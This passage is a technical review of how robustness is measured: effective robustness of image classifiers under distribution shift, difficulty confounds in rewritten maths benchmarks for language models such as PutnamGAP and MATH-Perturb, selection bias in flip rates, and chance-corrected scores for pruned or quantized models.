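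*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) derives a near-straight line for a simple two-class problem, provided that the shift moves the data in a random direction unrelated to the training data. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) show, without using a scale of difficulty, that a line must appear if better models get right nearly everything that weaker models get right and the shift does not change the mix of images too much. They checked the first condition on pairs of models drawn from 66 ImageNet models. The share of images that only the weaker model got right was always below 9%, and it was below 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

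Their example of what happens without the second condition has three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, where each model gets right every image that the weaker ones do. The middle model is therefore right and the weakest wrong on 10% of the images, and only the best model is right on another 10%. Suppose that in a new test set the first group grows to 40% of the images, the second disappears, and all three models are right on another 50%. The accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two. It would seem remarkably robust, although only the mix of images has changed.

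### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues turned the line into a standard of comparison. They tested 204 models in 213 settings, including ImageNetV2, and fitted the line to 78 standard models, which researchers had trained on ImageNet without any special measures for robustness:

expected log-odds on shifted images = w × log-odds on original images + b

Here w is the slope and b is the intercept. Converting the result back gives a model's expected accuracy on the shifted images. The model's *effective robustness* is its actual accuracy on those images minus its expected accuracy.

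Suppose w is 1 and b is −0.5, close to the values for the line through AlexNet and ResNet-152 (0.93 and −0.48). The table shows two imaginary systems under this assumption.

| | Original accuracy | Log-odds | Expected log-odds | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy | Drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System J | 90% | 2.20 | 1.70 | 84.5% | 84% | 6 points | −0.5 points |
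| System K | 80% | 1.39 | 0.89 | 70.8% | 73% | 7 points | +2.2 points |

K lost 7 points, less than the 9.2 that a standard model with 80% accuracy would have lost. J lost 6, slightly more than the 5.5 expected of a standard model with 90% accuracy, but this difference is too small to mean much because a test of 10,000 images has a sampling error of about 0.7 points at J's accuracy. Relative mCE would still rank J higher, because it compares rises in error and J had the smaller drop in accuracy.

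If the slope is 1, a model has positive effective robustness exactly when its log-odds drop is less than 0.5. With any other slope this rule no longer holds, because the expected drop varies with a model's original accuracy, in a way determined by the baseline models. Using the baseline models to set the expected drop partly settles the choice of scale. AlexNet and PNASNet both lie near the ImageNetV2 line, so neither counts as more robust, whatever their absolute or log-odds drops. The final subtraction is still somewhat arbitrary because it is in percentage points. K's surplus of 2.2 points equals 0.11 in log-odds, but the same surplus would equal 0.60 for a model expected to reach 95%.

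A model can also rise above the line while becoming less accurate. Suppose researchers made K by retraining a standard model that scored 84% on the original images and 76.1% on the shifted ones. K's effective robustness is positive, but it makes more mistakes on the shifted images than the standard model did. Taori and colleagues therefore define *relative robustness* as the accuracy on shifted images after an intervention minus the accuracy before it, which is −3.1 points for K. They argue that a useful intervention should raise both measures.

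The two measures diverged on one of the study's tests, which takes the worst result among neighbouring frames of a video. Models trained on images altered to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5.

On ImageNetV2, few models were far above the line. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on much more data, and even their gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 classes was 2.1 points above the line, and some networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was 0.2 points below it. Average accuracy on artificial corruptions, such as those in ImageNet-C, was only weakly related to effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24.

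The same models can lie on the line for one shift and well above it for another. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) evaluated 55 models pre-trained on other data before ImageNet. None exceeded the line by more than 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, but some were well above it on ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes.

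Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training helps with unfamiliar inputs but doesn't correct misleading patterns in the ImageNet training data. To test this, they tinted training images so that the colour helped to predict the label, then removed that link in the test images. Pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness to this change, but they had a clear advantage when the test images had tints that never appeared in training. A model's effective robustness therefore depends on the shift being tested.

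### What the baseline treats as normal

A model with an effective robustness of zero is typical for its accuracy, but it may still be fragile. If every baseline model shares a weakness, the line includes the resulting drop in accuracy as though harder images had caused it. Since people do about equally well on the original images and ImageNetV2, much of the 9-point drop expected of a model with 80% accuracy may be avoidable. To guard against this misreading, Taori and colleagues also plot the line on which both accuracies are equal, where an ideally robust model would fall. Effective robustness is still useful for the narrower purpose of testing whether a new training method does more than raise accuracy everywhere.

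The result also depends on which models set the baseline. If a newer group of models gave an intercept of −0.3 instead of −0.5, K's expected accuracy would rise to 74.8% and its effective robustness would fall from +2.2 to −1.8 points, without any change in K. An effective robustness figure should therefore be reported with its baseline, and figures from different baselines are not comparable.

### Models trained on other data

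A baseline of ImageNet-trained models is especially doubtful for models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions from the web. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images. The YFCC models generally seemed more robust when they predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly seemed more robust when they predicted it from accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC. A model tends to do worse on a reference set unlike its training data, which lowers the accuracy expected of it and makes its result on the shifted images look better.

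Their solution uses both reference sets at once:

expected log-odds = w₁ × log-odds on ImageNet + w₂ × log-odds on the second set + b

This replaces the line with a plane. On average over four shifted test sets, the effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.6 points to 0.8, and that of models trained on LAION-15M, another collection of captioned web images, fell from 6.0 points to zero. The plane also predicted accuracy much better. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, it explained 98% of the variation in the comparison with LAION models, up from 22% with the line.

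The LAION models helped set the plane, so it is not surprising that they lie close to it. Models that Shi and colleagues left out of the fit provide a firmer test. For OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. For WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after further training on ImageNet, it fell from 8.3 points to 4.7.

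The advantage is no longer unexplained, but the models still give the additional correct answers. The OpenCLIP models scored about 40 points higher on ImageNet-R than ImageNet accuracy alone would predict, which matters to anyone who needs to classify paintings. The method also requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so it cannot be used on models whose developers keep that data private.

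### When the line bends

Accuracy on some shifted test sets does not rise in a straight line with accuracy on the original images. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on the original images came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. This bend comes from how the images were chosen, but if a single straight line were fitted, it would look like a difference in robustness between models. Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines below and above ResNet-50's accuracy.

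*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a bend in a different situation, where the shift changes how common two groups are. In the original test, 90% of items come from a majority group and 10% from a minority, while the shifted test has equal numbers of each. Suppose one model gets 90% of majority items and 40% of minority items right, and a better one gets 95% and 70%. Their original accuracies are 85% and 92.5%, but their shifted accuracies are 65% and 82.5%. If minority accuracy improves mainly among the best models, the trend steepens, and a straight line fitted to weaker models will predict too low a shifted accuracy for the best ones. They will then look unusually robust, even though every model with the same original accuracy does equally well on the shifted test.

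Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, warn against this kind of extrapolation. They compared CLIP-style training with ordinary classification on the same images, taking class labels from words in the captions. The ordinary classifiers were sometimes more robust than the CLIP-style models on LAION data but always less robust on YFCC data. They conclude that a trend among low-accuracy models may not continue at high accuracy unless the architecture, training objective, data and labelling method all stay the same. Shi and colleagues suggest using effective robustness only when the baseline fits well. That helps within the accuracy range of the baseline models, but a good fit between 20% and 80% is weak evidence about a model at 95%.

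### Checking whether size adds robustness

Clean accuracy can also mislead researchers who want to know which features make models robust. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on artificial images of 100 ImageNet classes. They used an image generator to apply 14 changes, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style, at gradually increasing strength. A strong change can make the object disappear, so they used an automatic filter that had to remove these failures but keep images that were merely difficult. In a hand-labelled sample, their filter wrongly removed 12% of valid images. A simpler filter removed 36% and made the drop in accuracy look too small.

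The ranking of the models often changed with the strength of the shift. With a painting style, for example, a standard vision transformer did better than the other models at low strength but worse at high strength. A baseline fitted at one strength therefore may not apply at another.

Larger models generally lost less accuracy, but they also tend to have higher clean accuracy (accuracy on unshifted images). To separate the two effects, Dünkel and colleagues calculated a *partial correlation* for DeiT3, a family of models in five sizes. They predicted both model size and shifted accuracy from clean accuracy, then correlated the errors of the two predictions. A positive result would mean that larger models do better than their clean accuracy suggests. The result was −0.358, and Dünkel and colleagues concluded that better clean accuracy, rather than additional parameters, explained the improvement.

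Their published accuracies make this conclusion less secure. The smallest and largest DeiT3 models both get 92% of the unshifted generated images right, but at the strongest setting they get 77% and 81%. All five models score within about a point of each other on unshifted images, while their accuracy at the strongest setting rises steadily with size. Accuracy on the unshifted images leaves much of that rise unexplained, though accuracy on real ImageNet photographs might explain more of it. Five models are also very few for this method. If each model counted as one data point, a partial correlation of −0.358 could easily occur by chance.

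### Recovering accuracy from a harder test set

Effective robustness adjusts for difficulty through the average scores of other models. When a test is harder because it contains more difficult items, researchers can instead adjust item by item. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, measure an item's difficulty by the average error of a group of earlier models on it. They sort items into difficulty levels and find a model's accuracy at each level. Overall accuracy is then a sum over the levels:

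accuracy = Σ (share of items at a level × accuracy at that level)

A model's accuracy on the original distribution can be estimated by taking its accuracy on the harder test's easy and hard items and weighting each by that group's share of the original test. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy items and 55% of hard items right. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 75%. If 80% of the original items were easy, its accuracy there would be 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = 87%, with the 12-point difference due entirely to the mix of items.

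This works only if, within each difficulty level, the harder test contains the same kinds of items, in the same proportions, as the original distribution. Its designers may include more hard items, but they must not favour a particular kind of hard item. The test must also include some items at every level that matters, because accuracy can't be measured at a level with none.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the method on three sets of small images by replacing half of a random sample with especially hard items. A convolutional network trained on the harder version of CIFAR-10 scored 69.1% on the harder test. Reweighting gave an estimate of 76.4% for the original distribution, where the network's measured accuracy was 76.7%. The method did worse when they also chose equal numbers of the added hard items from each class, which changed the kinds of items within a difficulty level. In that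 condition, the estimate for a simple network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, was 78.8%, and its measured accuracy was 75.0%.

Engstrom and colleagues had reweighted ImageNetV2 in much the same way, using workers' votes instead of model errors, and their finding about noise also applies here. If the difficulty scores are noisy, two items with the same score can differ in true difficulty depending on which set they came from. ImageNet-A is poorly suited to the method because its images were selected using one network's mistakes, so its hard images may differ in kind from other images of the same difficulty. Blurred or noisy copies do not meet the condition because the original test contains no such images at any level of difficulty.

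## Rewritten mathematics problems: separating fragility from a harder question

Effective robustness and reweighting both adjust scores after a test turns out to be harder. Researchers who test language models on mathematics write the altered problems themselves, so they can try to control difficulty before the test.

Researchers alter problems because a high score on published ones has several explanations. A model may have seen the solutions in its training data, or it may match familiar wording to a familiar method. A system that works from the content should do equally well when only the wording changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded 100 grade-school problems into 4,473 tests by introducing misspellings, irrelevant sentences and other changes. For most changes meant to preserve the answer, an automatic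 check confirms that the new text still implies the original, and a language model judges whether the meaning is preserved.

Even after such checks, a drop in accuracy is ambiguous. The new wording may have made the model fail, the model may have memorised the original problem, or the rewrite may contain a mistake or take more work to solve.

### Simple and hard changes

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) separate two kinds of change to a problem. A simple change leaves the original method usable, while a hard change makes that method fail and requires more difficult problem-solving skills.

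For example, suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of x² − 6x + 11. Rewriting the expression as (x − 3)² + 2 gives the answer, 2. A simple change would replace the expression with x² − 8x + 20, where the same method gives 4. A hard change might keep the expression but require x to be at least 5. The old method still gives 2, but at x = 3, which the new condition rules out. The correct answer is 6.

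*MATH-Perturb* contains 279 problems of each kind, all based on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. On the hard versions, accuracy fell by 16.5 points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 12.9 points for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. These drops cannot measure fragility alone, since the problems were meant to be harder. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that the hard changes make the solutions more complex.

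The wrong answers can be more informative than the drop in accuracy. A model that answers 2 in the example above has probably applied the old method without checking whether it still works, a failure that Huang and colleagues report. A model that accounts for the new condition but then makes an arithmetic mistake has failed differently, though both errors lower accuracy equally.

### Five versions of each Putnam problem

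Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, try to change a problem's setting without changing the plan of its solution. Their benchmark, PutnamGAP, starts from 1,051 problems used between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. It includes five altered versions of each problem.

Four of these only rename the symbols. In a problem about the volume of a buoy, the radius r becomes "radius" in the descriptive version, "monument" in the unrelated one, "perimeterlength" in the misleading one and "qzxwvtnp" in the garbled one. The mathematics stays the same, although long or misleading names may make a problem harder to read.

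The fifth version is a rewrite with a new setting and usually a new answer. OpenAI's o3 breaks the official solution into steps, describes each step in general terms, replaces some of the mathematical objects, and works forward to a new solution and question. Five o3 judges must then accept the result unanimously twice in a row, and o3 repairs any version they reject.

The table shows the accuracy of five of the 18 models tested, and the average of all 18.

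| Model | Original | Descriptive names | Unrelated names | Misleading names | Garbled names | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 59.0% | 56.6% | 55.9% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 47.6% | 49.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 23.0% | 22.2% | 21.7% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
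| Average of 18 | 28.3% | 27.5% | 25.6% | 25.4% | 25.1% | 18.3% |

Descriptive names lowered scores by about one point on average, each of the other renamings by about three, and rewriting by about ten. Hao and colleagues conclude that the models' main remaining weakness is difficulty carrying a proof plan into a new setting, and that stronger models have not overcome it.

The second part of that conclusion depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of original accuracy. The five strongest models lose 12 to 15 points on the rewrites, more than most of the others, but GPT-4o could not lose more than 6.5 because that was its original accuracy. The five strongest keep between 64% and 81% of their original accuracy, while the median for the other 13 is about 52%.

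### The same plan can take more work

The first part of the conclusion depends on whether the rewrites are as hard as the originals. The example Hao and colleagues use to explain their method suggests that some are not.

The original problem, from 1938, concerns a buoy made of a cylinder and two cones, each as tall as the cylinder. It asks which shape has the greatest volume for a given surface area S. If the cylinder has radius r and height h, then

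S = 2πrh + 2πr√(h² + r²)

To find h, a solver moves 2πrh to the left and squares both sides. The 4π²r²h² terms on both sides cancel, leaving h as a simple fraction. The volume becomes a short formula in r, and the best ratio of height to radius is (2/5)√5, or about 0.89.

The rewrite has one cone, half as tall as the cylinder, and counts the flat base as part of the surface:

S = 2πrh + πr√(r² + h²/4) + πr²

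Squaring now leaves 4π²r²h² on one side and a sixteenth of that on the other, so these terms don't cancel. The solver has to solve a quadratic equation for h and work with a much longer derivative. The best ratio k is the root of a cubic equation, 15k³ − 32k² + 96k − 128 = 0, or about 1.55.

Both solutions follow the same five steps: write down the area and volume, eliminate one variable, differentiate, check the ends of the range, and state the ratio. But the second and third steps take far more algebra in the rewrite. A model that solves the original but makes an algebra mistake in the rewrite may still have followed the right plan.

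Hao and colleagues also describe four cases in which o3 solved the original and failed the rewrite. Three of them have a different problem:

- One original let the solver choose between two questions, and o3 chose the one about quadratic polynomials. The rewrite is based on the other question, about determinants, and asks for more than the original did. The pair therefore compares o3's results on two unrelated questions.
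- Another original asks for the length of a curve. The rewrite asks for the length of "the segment" between two points on a curve, and o3 gave the straight-line distance. The paper counts this as a failure, but a segment between two points is usually a straight line.
- The third rewrite asks for a proof of something false. The original defines three infinite series, u, v and w, and asks for a proof that u³ + v³ + w³ − 3uvw = 1 for every x. The rewrite changes the first term of u from 1 to 2 and claims that the result is always 8. It is 8 when x = 0, but about 8.008 when x = 1.

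Four chosen examples cannot show how common such faults are among 1,051 rewrites, and a manual check of a tenth of the rewrites found no substantive errors. But the examples do undermine the paper's estimate that a flawed rewrite has less than a one in ten billion chance of passing the judges. That estimate assumes that the five judges make mistakes independently, although all five are the same model. It also takes their error rate from an audit of 25 rejected rewrites, which can reveal good rewrites that the judges rejected but not bad ones that they accepted.

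### Rewrites judged equally hard

Hao and colleagues accept that some rewrites are probably harder, and they tested how much this could explain. They gave another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each original problem and its rewrite in random order, with both solutions, and asked it to compare the difficulty of the two problems. It rated the rewrite as equally hard in 537 pairs, harder in 487 and easier in 27.

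On the 537 pairs judged equally hard, average accuracy fell from 21.5% on the originals to 18.1% on the rewrites, a drop of 3.4 points (95% interval 2.1 to 4.8). Seventeen of the 18 models did worse on the rewrites. Renaming the same problems lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.0 points, depending on the kind of name. In a separate test on 333 pairs of roughly similar length, rewriting lowered accuracy by 5.6 points.

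This supports a much weaker conclusion than the overall drop of ten points does. About half the pairs were judged equally hard, but they account for less than a fifth of the total loss. On those pairs, the drop was only 1.4 points larger for the rewrites than for the most harmful renaming. The difficulty ratings also come from one language model. Hao and colleagues decline to claim that the remaining pairs are equally hard, and conclude only that the drop is not confined to rewrites that look harder or much longer.

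Their other evidence comes from retesting each model on altered problems that it had failed but whose originals it had solved, with and without the beginning of an expert solution. With no help, models solved 23% to 27% of the renamed problems, depending on the kind of name, and 16% of the rewrites. With the expert opening, they solved 35% to 44% of the renamed problems and 23% of the rewrites.

Because the improvement was statistically significant only for renaming, Hao and colleagues infer that the two kinds of failure differ. However, the relative benefit was similar. On the renamed problems, models succeeded only with the expert opening in 90 cases and only without it in 28, a ratio of 3.2. On the rewrites, the counts were 15 and 6, a ratio of 2.5. Those 21 cases are too few to show whether the benefit was really smaller. Longer algebra would also leave more room for mistakes after a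 good start.

### Comparing results problem by problem

PutnamGAP's design allows a *paired comparison*, which matches each altered problem with its own original. In a smaller test of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, there were 76 problems with a usable result for both the original and the rewrite:

| | Rewrite right | Rewrite wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 19 | 24 | 43 |
| Original wrong | 6 | 27 | 33 |
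| Total | 25 | 51 | 76 |

The net drop is (24 − 6) ÷ 76, or 23.7 points. The 46 problems with the same result in both versions do not affect it. If rewriting made no difference on average, the 30 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur about once in 700 tests (McNemar's test). This shows that the rewrites lowered accuracy, but not whether the cause was a fragile model or harder problems.

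Hao and colleagues also report a *flip rate*, which they call the capability-loss rate. It is the share of originally solved problems that a model gets wrong in the altered version, here 24 ÷ 43, or 56%. They argue that this rate is fairer to weak models because it counts only problems a model can solve. For the 18 models in the main test, the median flip rate is 70% for rewrites and 40% for renaming.

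These figures look far worse than the drops in accuracy because they leave out results that changed from wrong to right. Across all 18 models, the flip rate for descriptive names is 30%. Since the models solved 28.3% of the originals, about 8.5 out of every 100 results changed from right to wrong. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, so about 7.7 must have changed from wrong to right, offsetting most of the losses.

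### The error in selecting solved problems

Chance alone can produce a substantial flip rate. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving any problem, in either version, and each attempt is independent. On 1,000 problems, the expected results are:

| | Rewrite right | Rewrite wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Original wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

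Accuracy is 90% in both conditions. But if a researcher keeps only the 900 problems that the model solved in their original form, accuracy seems to fall from 100% to 90%. This apparent drop comes from the selection, which keeps every lucky success on the originals but gives the rewrites no such advantage.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers test tools for AI agents, gives the general formula for the expected share of problems that change from right to wrong. If a model solves a given problem with probability p in the first condition and q in the second, and the attempts are independent, this share is the average of p(1 − q) over all problems. It is above zero even when p and q are equal, unless the model always solves or always fails each problem.

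The error is larger for weaker models. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem would fail 70% of the problems it had just solved, even if the second test were identical. If it always solved the same 30% of problems and never solved the rest, its flip rate would be zero. So the flip rate depends on how consistent a model is as well as on how the rewrite affects it. Hao and colleagues' results show that inconsistency matters, because models solved about a quarter of the renamed problems they had failed when they tried again without help.

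One remedy is to choose the problems with one run and measure the drop with another. In the example, a researcher could select the 900 problems solved in the first run, then test the model again on both versions of each. The model would solve 810 originals and 810 rewrites on average, so the false drop would disappear. Running the originals twice also gives a baseline flip rate, because any flips between identical runs come from chance.

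A few runs per problem are enough to estimate an average drop over many problems, but not to identify which problems became harder. Zhang imagines a model with a 50% chance of solving every problem in both conditions. With three runs of each version, it would by chance do worse in the second condition on about 34% of problems. Adding problems wouldn't reduce that percentage. More runs per problem would make a real change easier to detect, and Zhang recommends reporting how many problems can confidently be said to have become harder and how many might have.

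The average drop in PutnamGAP avoids this selection error because it includes every problem. The drop also persists in repeated runs. Hao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on 87 original problems and their rewrites, and accuracy was 26.4, 21.8 and 19.5 points lower on the rewrites. These runs don't show how much of the drop comes from harder problems.

### Dividing the variance in Brittlebench

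In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) try to separate each model's sensitivity to wording from the difficulty of the questions. They applied typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes to eight benchmarks, including two for mathematics, MathQA and GSM8K. They count a change as acceptable if it keeps the correct answer and all the information needed to reach it. For the types of change most likely to break this rule, a model judge found five failures in 2,400 examples.

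The method scores each answer as 1 or 0 and splits the variance of these scores in two:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within an item

The first part is large when a model gets some items right under every wording and others wrong under every wording. The second is large when its answer to the same item depends on the wording. Romanou and colleagues call the second part's share of the total the *brittleness score*. Two imaginary systems with the same accuracy can have opposite scores:

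| | Results | Accuracy | Variance between items | Variance within items | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System L | Half the items right under every wording, the rest under none | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| System M | Every item right under half the wordings | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |

Brittleness accounts for roughly half the variance for most of the open-weight models tested, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning. It explains over half the variance on the general-knowledge test MMLU, but much less on MathQA, where most of the variance is between items.

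The variance between items measures difficulty for one model, not for systems in general. If a model can't do geometry, it will fail every geometry problem under every wording, and the method will count this weakness as difficulty. If heavy typos made every problem harder for any system to read, the method would count the resulting errors as brittleness.

Chance adds to the score too, because Romanou and colleagues ran each wording of each item only once. The model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would have almost no true variance between items, so nearly all of its variance would count as brittleness even if wording had no effect. They therefore describe the part attributed to wording as an upper limit. Running each wording several times would let them measure chance separately.

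Their within-condition comparisons avoid the question of whether the rewritten problems are harder. When they ranked six open-weight models before and after a single change, the order differed in 63% of cases, though some models may have been close enough to swap places by chance.

### Making problems harder on purpose

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, take the opposite approach from PutnamGAP and try to make problems harder. They measure difficulty with *item response theory*, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as

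probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − d))

where θ is ability and d is difficulty. The log-odds of success are therefore θ − d. This resembles the account of skill and difficulty that Recht and colleagues offered for ImageNetV2, but it uses log-odds instead of the normal curve.

Li and colleagues had 35 language models answer 2,000 mathematics questions and used the results to estimate each question's difficulty. They then trained a program to predict from the text which of two questions is harder. Finally, they trained a rewriting model, RIDE-8B, by rewarding it when this program rated its new question harder than the original and when another model judged the question and answer correct.

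RIDE-8B rewrote 30 problems from the 2024 AIME and 40 from the 2023 AMC, two American school competitions. Its output needed heavy checking, since GPT-5 judged only 42.5% of its rewrites correct in one test. GPT-5 also filtered the final problems before people checked the answers, and this filtering may have favoured GPT-5 when it was later tested on them.

On the AIME problems, GPT-5 fell from 93.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two questions. Llama 4 Scout fell from nine correct answers to one, a relative drop of 89%. Across the 23 models in the published results, the average relative drop was about 34% on AIME and 15% on AMC. Li and colleagues interpret smaller relative drops as greater robustness and conclude that proprietary models are generally more robust than open ones.

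The Rasch model predicts much the same pattern from difficulty alone. If every question becomes harder by one unit of log-odds, a model that scored 88% has a relative drop of 17%, while one that scored 50% has a relative drop of 46%.

To argue that the accuracy drops they found reflect fragility, Li and colleagues examined rewrites that made only surface changes, such as new numbers or distracting information. On these, models changed from right to wrong significantly more often than from wrong to right, according to McNemar's test. But they assumed, without testing it, that the surface changes left the problems equally hard for people. The test would give the same result if the distracting information had made the problems harder for people too.

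Item response theory could help separate the two explanations if researchers used it differently. They could have a panel of models answer both the original and rewritten problems, estimate the difficulty of each problem, and predict a new model's score on the rewrites from its ability on the originals. A score well below that prediction would suggest a weakness specific to the new model. As with effective robustness, any weakness that the whole panel shared would still count as difficulty.

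## Compressed language models: correcting for guessing and answer format

In the cases so far, only the inputs changed, but developers also change models themselves, mostly to make them cheaper to run. *Pruning* removes some of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), usually by setting them to zero. *Quantization* stores each weight less precisely, using fewer bits. Both can damage a model. To find out which abilities it loses first, researchers compare its scores on different tasks, but those tasks may require answers in different forms, some of which are easier to get right than others.

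Researchers often find that compression harms a language model's reasoning more than its knowledge. For example, in *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) pruned half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with a method called Wanda. On average, the model kept 84% of its accuracy on knowledge benchmarks but only 40% on reasoning benchmarks. All the knowledge benchmarks are multiple choice, while two of the three reasoning benchmarks require a written answer.

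### How guessing hides damage

Suppose a model scores 60% on both a four-option multiple-choice test and a written-answer test, and damage then destroys all its knowledge. Its written score falls to zero, but random guessing still gives about 25% on the multiple-choice test, so the model seems to have kept 42% of its accuracy there.

The next table shows this effect in von Rad and colleagues' results for a harsher version of Wanda, which removes two of every four neighbouring weights. The last column rescales the scores so that guessing counts as zero.

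| Benchmark | Answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Retention | Retention corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Four options | 61.4% | 27.6% | 45% | 7% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Four options | 79.1% | 47.9% | 60% | 42% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | Four options | 33.3% | 24.6% | 74% | −5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Written | 76.8% | 4.4% | 6% | 6% |
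| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Written | 30.2% | 3.8% | 13% | 13% |

Without the correction, the model seems to keep far more of its general knowledge than of its school mathematics, but the corrected scores show that it has lost almost all of both. GPQA-Diamond seems the most robust of the five benchmarks, but the model was never far above chance on it, and von Rad and colleagues suspect that the multiple-choice format explains this result.

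The correction does not remove every difference. HellaSwag still keeps 42%. Under the milder version of Wanda, MMLU keeps 43% after correction and GSM8K keeps 25%, so the gap between them shrinks from 41 points to about 18.

### The chance-corrected score

The correction in the table is the one used by Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*:

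retained score = (a(d) − k) ÷ (a(0) − k)

Here a(d) is the model's accuracy at damage strength d, a(0) is its accuracy before any damage, and k is the accuracy that guessing would give. k is 25% with four options, 50% with two, and zero for a written answer with no options. A retained score of 1 means the damage did not lower accuracy, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing.

This formula follows from a simple account of guessing. Suppose a model can answer a share p of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, with probability k of being right. Its accuracy is then p + (1 − p)k, and subtracting k leaves p(1 − k). Dividing the compressed model's value by the original model's cancels 1 − k and leaves the share of questions the original could answer without guessing that the compressed model still can.

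The correction can reverse a comparison. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted about 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the description of each problem and the question. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.) This degrades the input and leaves the model intact, but the arithmetic is the same. For Mistral-7B, they found:

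| | Accuracy, short input | Accuracy, long input | Points lost | Share lost | Share lost, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.6% | 36.4% | 34.2 | 48% | 48% |
| MMLU | 54.1% | 33.8% | 20.3 | 38% | 70% |

On MMLU, the model retained (33.8 − 25) ÷ (54.1 − 25) = 8.8 ÷ 29.1, or 30%, of its above-chance accuracy, so it lost 70%. Its loss was larger on GSM8K by both uncorrected measures, but larger on MMLU after the correction. With 1,000 MMLU questions, sampling error in the 70% figure is about five points, too little to explain the reversal.

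The reversal does not show that long inputs impair knowledge more than mathematics. The GSM8K prompts included worked reasoning steps, so the model had less to work out for itself. Mistral-7B also had more trouble finding the MMLU text in long inputs. The share of MMLU problems it could recite word for word fell from 97.4% with short inputs to 68.5% with long ones, compared with a fall from 95.3% to 84.6% for GSM8K. Du and colleagues' main conclusion, that longer inputs lower accuracy, does not depend on which task lost more.

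### When the correction misleads

The formula assumes a model that doesn't know the answer still picks one of the options. In another test by Du and colleagues, which used blank spaces instead of essays, a Claude model's MMLU accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Random guessing would almost never score so low on that many questions, so the model probably often failed to give a valid option. Its retained score of −18% therefore combines the effects of lost knowledge and wrongly formatted answers.

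The correction also magnifies noise when the original accuracy is close to chance. Llama-3.1-8B started only 8.3 points above chance on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, so a single question changes its retained score by about 6 points. Wang and Bagci avoid this in their own experiments by using a task only if the intact model scores at least 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score, or at least 55% accuracy with four options. Mistral-7B's MMLU accuracy of 54.1%, which they present as an example, would narrowly fail this rule.

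### One set of tasks, seven kinds of damage

Even after correcting for chance, tasks still differ in subject, scoring and answer format at the same time. Wang and Bagci separated these factors by testing every task in every format. They damaged eight models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT and the quantization method GPTQ.

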